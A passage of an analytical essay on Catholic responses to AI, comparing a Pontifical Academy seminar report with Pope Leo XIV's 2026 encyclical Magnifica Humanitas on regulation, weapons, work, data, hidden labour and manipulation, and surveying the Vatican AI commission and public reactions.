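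If prudence depends on practice, people may lose it when software makes their decisions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a medical skill. Four Polish clinics gave doctors an AI system that helped them spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the system, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients. After it was introduced, they found growths in 22% of patients when they worked without it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Scherz's argument does not rule out all predictions. A warning that a patient is likely to get worse overnight can inform a nurse's judgment, provided the nurse has time to consider it.

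### AI in public deliberation

Lisa Schirch is more hopeful about democracy than most critics of AI. She told Notre Dame Law School that AI "could revitalize democracy" by helping large numbers of people deliberate on issues such as climate and immigration, but could also undermine it. She told Turner that some platforms use AI to help decision-makers by summarising what the public wants. She likes these platforms because the public can "actually frame the conversation", whereas in an ordinary opinion poll people can only answer someone else's questions.

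On Polis, an open-source platform, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, but they can't reply, which removes much of the opportunity to argue. The software groups people who vote similarly and looks for statements that appeal to all the groups. A simple way to score a statement is to multiply its levels of support in each group.

| | Support in the group of 800 | Support in the group of 200 | Overall support | Score |
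|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement A** | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| **Statement B** | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42 |

Statement A would win a majority vote, but statement B has a much higher score because both groups like it. A feed that ranks posts by number of reactions would probably favour A because it gives people more to argue about. In 2015 organisers in Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber, and the government adopted several of the points drivers and passengers agreed on.

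Newer systems write the statements as well. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted a statement for the whole group, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

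Schirch's own example is the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of Israeli and Palestinian organisations. Konya and colleagues (2025) describe how, between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, about 138 peacebuilders from the two sides used AI to find common ground. They produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. This is impressive during a war, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace, and the method might produce much less agreement among people who had not.

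These trials are good evidence that AI can help people find positions they share. There is much less evidence that governments act on the results, and officials can ignore a consultation they dislike. The organisers also have a good deal of power, since they choose the question and the people they invite. On an open platform, someone could use AI to create thousands of false participants. Organisers can reduce that risk by inviting a random sample of citizens and checking their identities, though this gives up some of the scale that Schirch hopes for. A statement that everyone supports, such as "Immigration should be fair", may also be too vague to decide anything.

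Schirch also worries about environmental damage, exploitative labour and biased data. Her ethics ratings would let people consider these when choosing a platform. Car safety is much easier to rate because engineers can crash two cars in the same way and measure the damage. An ethics score combines things with no common unit. Suppose platform A gets 9 out of 10 for privacy and 3 for its treatment of workers, while platform B gets 5 and 6. If both count equally, A scores higher, 6 to 5.5. If treatment of workers counts for 60%, B scores higher, 5.6 to 5.4. Publishing the separate scores would let users apply their own priorities.

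Someone independent would have to do the rating. Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit project, has scored large technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression since 2015, mostly from the policies they publish. A company's policies may look better than its products, so raters would also need access to the systems themselves. Meta has accepted some outside scrutiny through its Oversight Board, which Paolo Carozza co-chairs. The board can overrule the company on individual posts but can't force it to redesign its feed.

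Ratings put pressure on a company only if its customers can leave. A driver can buy another brand of car, but someone who leaves a social network may lose contact with people who stay. Chatbots are easier to replace, so ratings might work better for them, especially if schools and public agencies refused to buy those with poor scores.

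## The papal encyclical that followed and the response to both texts

Leo XIV took up most of the seminar's subjects in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and published ten days later. It has 245 numbered paragraphs and covers much more than the 14-page report. The table compares the encyclical with the seminar participants' proposals, because it is unclear which of those proposals the academy adopted in the report.

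| | The seminar | The encyclical | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulation** | A binding global framework with enforcement, and a halt to the AI race | Strong laws, independent oversight and sometimes slower adoption, but no general AI treaty | 5, 106–110, 225–226 |
| **Weapons** | O'Connell's shift from attack to defence | Human control of every lethal decision; "just war" theory is outdated | 183, 192, 197–200 |
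| **Work** | Gardels's case for wider ownership | Protection of jobs, with retraining when employers automate | 148–164 |
| **Concentrated power** | Warnings about monopolies; fair access | The same, and shared control of data | 95–96, 108–110, 178 |
| **New forms of slavery** | Little, though Schirch worries about exploitative labour | Condemnation of hidden labour and trafficking; checks on supply chains | 173–179 |
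| **Manipulation** | Neuro-rights and "cognitive integrity" | Open rules for selecting content, and age limits, but no neuro-rights | 132–142, 170–171 |

The encyclical is less specific than the seminar's proposals on regulation and ownership, and more specific on weapons, children and hidden labour.

### Regulation and the pace of AI

Leo XIV thinks appeals to ethics are not enough. In paragraph 106 he asks for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight, and in paragraph 225 he wants diplomats to negotiate shared rules for cyberspace, though he proposes no inspectors or penalties. He calls the UN essential and says it needs profound reforms, but does not describe them. The seminar's participants went further by asking for binding rules and a means of enforcing them.

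The participants called for a halt to the race to build AI, whereas paragraph 106 of the encyclical defends a slower pace "in adopting AI", so they may also have wanted to slow something different. If a hospital waits two years before it lets software read its scans, it has slowed adoption, but the developer can keep training larger models. The pope criticises the "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" in paragraph 110, but his remedy is to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from rivalry and monopoly and opening it to debate. No government could enforce that as written, because it describes an attitude more than a specific action.

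Paragraph 107 contains an argument that does not appear in the accounts of the seminar. Developers use the word "alignment" for making an AI system act on human values. Leo XIV objects that a few companies would choose those values for everyone else, and he wants the public to debate them. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on how their models should behave, which makes a debate possible but leaves the companies free to ignore it. Debate also may not produce agreement, since people use the same model in countries that disagree about religion and free speech.

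### Weapons and just war

In paragraph 198 Leo XIV writes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". In the next paragraph he sets three tests for military AI: whether investigators can identify who was responsible, whether people had time for moral judgement, and whether the technology protects civilians. O'Connell would probably accept all of this, but her proposal at the seminar depended on separating defence from attack, and Leo warns in paragraph 183 that armies can quickly turn defensive technology to attack.

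Taken literally, paragraph 198 would forbid software in interceptors like Ukraine's from destroying an uncrewed drone, because the destruction is "irreversible" even though it kills nobody. Paragraph 200 restricts only decisions to use "lethal force", so it would allow this. Paragraph 200's wording is more sensible, since almost any military use of explosives is irreversible.

Paragraph 200 also requires that people be able to reconstruct how a military system reached its decisions. Yet in paragraph 98 the pope accepts that developers "cultivate" modern AI more than they build it, and that its internal computations remain unknown. If so, nobody can fully reconstruct why a neural network picked a target, and the requirement would exclude most modern targeting software. A weaker reading would require only a record of what the sensors detected, what the software recommended and who approved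 the strike. Armies could keep such a record and courts could use it, but it would not explain why the software made its recommendation.

Paragraph 192 concerns war in general. Just-war theory, the traditional Catholic account of when a state may fight, requires among other things that war be a last resort, have a serious chance of success and not cause worse evils than it removes. Leo XIV calls the theory "now outdated" because people have used it to justify any kind of war, but he keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". He also keeps some of the theory's conditions, repeating in paragraph 197 that force must be a last resort and regretting in paragraph 203 that governments neglect proportionality. He seems to reject the theory as a permission to fight but accept its limits.

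It is less clear whether one state may still fight to defend another. The UN Charter allows this, but self-defence in the strictest sense might not include it. Paragraph 216 adds that neutrality is unjust in some conflicts, but it doesn't explain whether help for the victim can include weapons, which a Catholic government would need to know when deciding whether to send autonomous drones to Ukraine.

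### Work and unemployment

Leo XIV believes that people develop through work, so he wants to protect jobs as well as incomes. In paragraph 152 he makes the protection of employment the "general rule". In paragraph 149 he accepts financial help for the poor in emergencies, but not as the only response. Francis had called for a basic income by name, and Leo does not repeat the call here. Paragraph 149 is hard to reconcile with a permanent payment that replaces work, but it is compatible with a modest one alongside jobs. In paragraph 153 Leo asks for "new rights of access to essential goods", which might include such a payment.

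The pope sees the same problem with capital as Gardels but proposes a different remedy. He warns in paragraph 160 that income from capital may replace income from labour, and he wants savings to be lent to businesses that create jobs. Most people would still live on wages under this plan. If AI allowed new businesses to grow with very few employees, the loans would produce profits but few jobs, and people without capital would gain more from Gardels's plan.

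The most practical proposal, in paragraph 156, is that every introduction of automation should come with "verifiable measures" to protect employment, retrain workers and give them a say. For example, an insurer that wanted software to do the work of 200 claims staff might have to publish how many would keep their jobs and who would pay to retrain the rest. The pope does not say who would verify these measures.

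The proposal also doesn't cover workers who lose their jobs because a competitor uses automation. A new insurer that uses software from its first day has no claims staff to protect. If its policies are 10% cheaper, it may take so many customers that the older company closes, and the 200 lose their jobs although their employer never automated anything. A levy on the whole industry could pay for their retraining, whichever company had caused the loss.

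### Concentrated power and data

The encyclical's warnings about power resemble those Gardels gave at the seminar. In paragraph 95 Leo XIV writes that large companies control platforms, data and computing power more often than states do, and in paragraph 109 he refers to "the new monopolies of AI". He wants universal access to the technology and to the education people need to use it, but he does not choose between breaking up companies, regulating them and building public alternatives. On energy and water, he asks for more sustainable technology in paragraph 101 but proposes no limit or charge.

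The pope is more definite about data. He writes in paragraph 108 that because many people contribute to data, its ownership should not be left entirely in private hands, and societies should find ways to manage it as a shared good. In paragraph 178, he compares the extraction of health data from poor regions to colonialism and asks that individuals regain the power to decide who uses their data and for whose benefit.

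These two aims can conflict. Suppose 1,000 patients contribute to a shared medical database and 200 later withdraw, most of them from one ethnic minority. Software trained on the remaining 800 records will probably work less well for that minority, including members who wanted to take part. If the hospital refuses to delete the 200 records, it protects the shared good by overriding those patients' decision. The Māori broadcaster's licence can partly resolve this conflict because a community sets the terms together, but some members may still disagree with the majority.

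### New forms of slavery

The encyclical's largest addition is its discussion of the labour behind AI and of human trafficking. Leo XIV points out in paragraph 173 that AI depends on people who label data, remove disturbing content and mine raw materials, often for very low pay. He adds that criminals use online platforms to recruit and control trafficking victims.

He also asks pardon for the Church's record on slavery. He admits in paragraph 176 that popes legitimised slavery in the early modern period, and that the Church formally and absolutely condemned it only in the nineteenth century, notably under Leo XIII. A note adds that as late as 1866 the Vatican's doctrinal office still distinguished moral from immoral aspects of slavery. The pope takes this history as a reason to look for injustices that people tolerate today. It is also a reason for some modesty about the Church's present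 judgements on AI, which later popes may have to correct.

The paragraph groups together very different kinds of harm. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. That is exploitative, but unlike trafficked children, those workers could resign. Their situation calls for better pay and psychological care, while trafficking calls for police action. The pope also writes of children crushing material that contains rare earths. The best-documented child labour in electronics is in Congolese cobalt mining. Cobalt is not a rare earth, and most of it goes into batteries, so phones and electric cars contribute more to this child labour than AI does.

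Paragraph 179 calls on companies to make their supply chains transparent and to check them for forced labour. A similar US law passed in 2010 required companies to disclose whether certain minerals came from Congo or its neighbours, and many buyers responded by avoiding the region. Parker, Foltz and Elsea estimated in 2016 that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the affected mines, probably because families lost income. Checks on AI supply chains could also leave workers worse off unless they reward companies that stay and improve conditions.

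### Manipulation

Leo XIV treats truth as a common good, but in paragraph 132 he denies that it comes from "centralized or automated control". In paragraph 137 he calls for rules that make it clearer how platforms select content. He is more specific about children. In paragraph 142 he supports legal age limits and requiring companies to share the responsibility that now falls on parents. Australia had already barred people under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks in December 2025.

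In paragraph 171, the pope calls for "proportionate limits on the use of intrusive technologies", referring to mass data collection and profiling. A lawyer could extend the principle to brain headsets, but he does not mention neuro-rights. The neuro-right to mental enhancement would fit badly with the encyclical, since in paragraphs 115 to 117 he criticises transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits through technology. Medical implants would fit better, since he welcomes technology that relieves suffering.

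He shares some of Snead's concern about chatbots that imitate friendship. In paragraph 100 he writes that users may gradually lose the desire for human company, which he considers a greater danger than mistaking the program for a person.

### Whether the report influenced the encyclical

None of the encyclical's 224 notes cites the report, while *Antiqua et Nova* appears in seven. The report came out early enough to be included, since two of the six Church texts on AI listed in note 123 are more recent: a message by Leo XIV from two days later and an International Theological Commission document from 18 days later. The report's low rank does not fully explain the omission, because the commission is also an advisory body and the pope quotes Tolkien elsewhere.

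The one indirect link with the academy is in paragraph 23, where the pope quotes John Paul II on how the social sciences help the Church to teach. The quotation comes from the letter that founded the academy. The quotation supports the academy's general purpose but is not evidence that the pope used its work on AI.

Some passages in the encyclical resemble ideas from people at the seminar. Paragraph 155 asks politicians, unions, businesses and scientists to write new protections for workers together, much as Béliz proposes, but both men could easily have reached this idea separately by extending the model of the International Labour Organization. The pope probably influenced the participants' use of "disarming", since he spoke of a "disarming" peace on the day of his election, five months before the seminar.

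Shared unusual ideas would be better evidence than shared language. The seminar's most distinctive proposals were neuro-rights, ethics ratings for platforms, universal basic capital and a shift to defensive military AI. The encyclical's chapters on AI adopt none of them, and paragraph 183 gives a reason to doubt the proposal on military AI.

Academy members may still have advised the pope privately, since popes rarely name the people who help them with drafts. No first-hand account of such advice has come to light. In the Irish Examiner's *The story of Pope Leo’s ‘landmark’ text on AI technology*, a member of the launch panel recalls a "surprise request" to help present the encyclical, which does not show involvement in drafting it. Overall, the evidence suggests that the report had little or no direct influence.

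### The Vatican commission on AI

The academy now has a more formal way to be heard through the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which brings together several dicasteries, or Vatican departments. The pope approved the commission in a decision dated 12 May 2026, which the Vatican made public four days later. *Pope Leo XIV*, from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, lists seven members: the departments for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication, and the academies for life, sciences and social sciences. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Vatican City administration send observers. The human development department coordinates the commission for its first year and has given the task to Cardinal Michael Czerny, the department's former head.

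The commission's main duty is to help its members share information about their AI projects, including rules for using AI inside the Holy See. It also plans to talk to outside experts and to support local churches. It has no authority over governments or companies, and the academy is only one of its seven members. The commission could not have shaped the encyclical as a body, because the pope signed the encyclical three days after he approved the commission.

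The Vatican's AI commission first met on 17 June, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*. Do Rzeczy's *Co Kościół myśli o AI?* (2026) reports that the meeting's central message was that AI should serve human dignity, the common good and the Church's mission. Czerny has since spoken in public about the encyclical's themes. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* reports that he also wants young people to learn intellectual humility and a love of truth.

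In December Czerny said the commission was just getting started. According to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026), the commission meets about once a month and is preparing a website. It also plans to ask dioceses in different countries what they are already doing about AI. Czerny hopes to propose guidelines for the Vatican and for local churches, so that administrators, priests and ordinary Catholics use AI well.

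Such guidelines could have practical effects, because Catholic organisations run more than 5,000 hospitals and roughly 200,000 schools. In paragraph 164 of the encyclical, Leo XIV asks that people be able to understand and contest decisions that algorithms influence. If the commission turned this into advice for buyers, a hospital could refuse software if the maker would not explain the software's results. However, dioceses and religious orders control most of these institutions and would have to choose to follow the advice. The guidelines would also do nothing about treaties, weapons or the ownership of capital.

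### How the report was received

The report seems to have attracted little attention. EWTN News left it out of a survey of Church texts on AI in May 2026, and no review, citation or official use of it has been found. This is weak evidence that people ignored it, since officials can use a policy paper without citing it. In the Brazilian library's catalogue record for the seminar, *Digital Rerum Novarum*, the fields for reviews and citing works are empty, but so is the author field, so the librarians may never have completed the record.

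The academy published its report four months before Leo XIV's first encyclical, which covered the same subject, and journalists and scholars turned to the encyclical because it had more authority. The report might have been more useful had it come afterwards. Leo XIV repeats in paragraph 24 of the encyclical that Catholic social teaching is not a set of technical solutions, so someone else has to work out, for example, who should verify an employer's promises to retrain its staff. The academy could still do this in a later report.

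### Responses to the encyclical

The encyclical drew responses from economists, lawyers and philosophers. Mathias Risse, who works on human rights and technology at Harvard, had expected the pope to write about AI, but not so specifically. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who wants the industry to build tools that help people instead of imitating them, thought the encyclical did not go far enough.

Leo XIV is closer to this view than Acemoglu's title, *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, might suggest. In paragraph 150 he asks for systems designed around people, and in paragraph 152 he hopes that technology will support human activity. But when he addresses developers directly, in paragraph 111, he appeals to their sense of responsibility. He does not discuss why it is profitable for them to build replacements for workers.

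Taxes are one reason employers may automate a job even when doing so saves nothing before tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a worker costs an employer 100 before tax and software that does the same job costs 110. After tax, the worker costs 125 and the software 115.5, so the employer chooses the software. If both were taxed at 15%, the worker would cost 115 and the software 126.5, and the employer would keep the worker. The encyclical supports fairer taxes in paragraphs 162 and 164, but as a way to reduce inequality. The pope could have gone further in Acemoglu's direction by asking governments to stop rewarding such automation.

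General principles can nevertheless become precise when someone with legal power applies them. The Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* concedes that the Vatican can't write safety standards or police data centres. But it gives the example of H. B. Higgins, an Australian judge who drew on *Rerum Novarum* in 1907. Parliament had offered a tax exemption to manufacturers who paid "fair and reasonable" wages, without defining the phrase. Higgins had to set a figure and chose seven shillings a day, enough for an unskilled labourer to support a family. The High Court struck down the tax law the next year, but his standard influenced Australian wages for decades. Laws on AI also contain undefined terms, such as "effective" human oversight, and judges may look to the encyclical for help interpreting them.

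David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, defended the encyclical on grounds of international law in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Much of the encyclical can support legal arguments. The tests in paragraph 199 overlap with existing legal duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to hold commanders responsible, and in paragraph 202 Leo XIV regrets that states weaken or bypass international courts. A government can therefore accept many of the pope's conclusions without sharing his faith.

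Scheffer's suggestion that AI may one day spare civilians is compatible with the pope's ban on giving lethal decisions to machines if software is allowed to stop a strike but not to start one. Using software to turn a missile away from a bus, for example, would not give it a decision to kill anybody. The rule would be imperfect, since a missile turned away by mistake could leave an enemy free to kill others, but it would be easier to apply than a general demand for human control.

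From the free-market side, Coniglio fears that the pope's language about AI monopolies will encourage bad policy. Leo XIV does not ask governments in the encyclical to break up any company, and in paragraph 157 he calls business a possible "vocation" that creates wealth and improves lives. Coniglio's worry is still reasonable, because a politician who wanted to break up a successful company could quote paragraph 110 on "monopolistic control" without having to prove that a monopoly existed. Paragraph 108 is harder to classify. It would limit private ownership of data, and free-market critics usually oppose such limits, but if companies had to share data, new competitors could enter the market more easily.

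Critics on this side could make a better case against paragraph 161, in which the pope writes that inequality is widening "both within and between countries". The *World Inequality Report 2022* supports only the claim about inequality within countries. Between 1980 and 2020, the gap between the richest tenth and the poorest half of people within countries grew from about 8.5 times to 15 times. The corresponding gap between rich and poor countries fell from about 50 times to a little under 40, largely because China and India grew quickly after their economies became more open to markets and trade.
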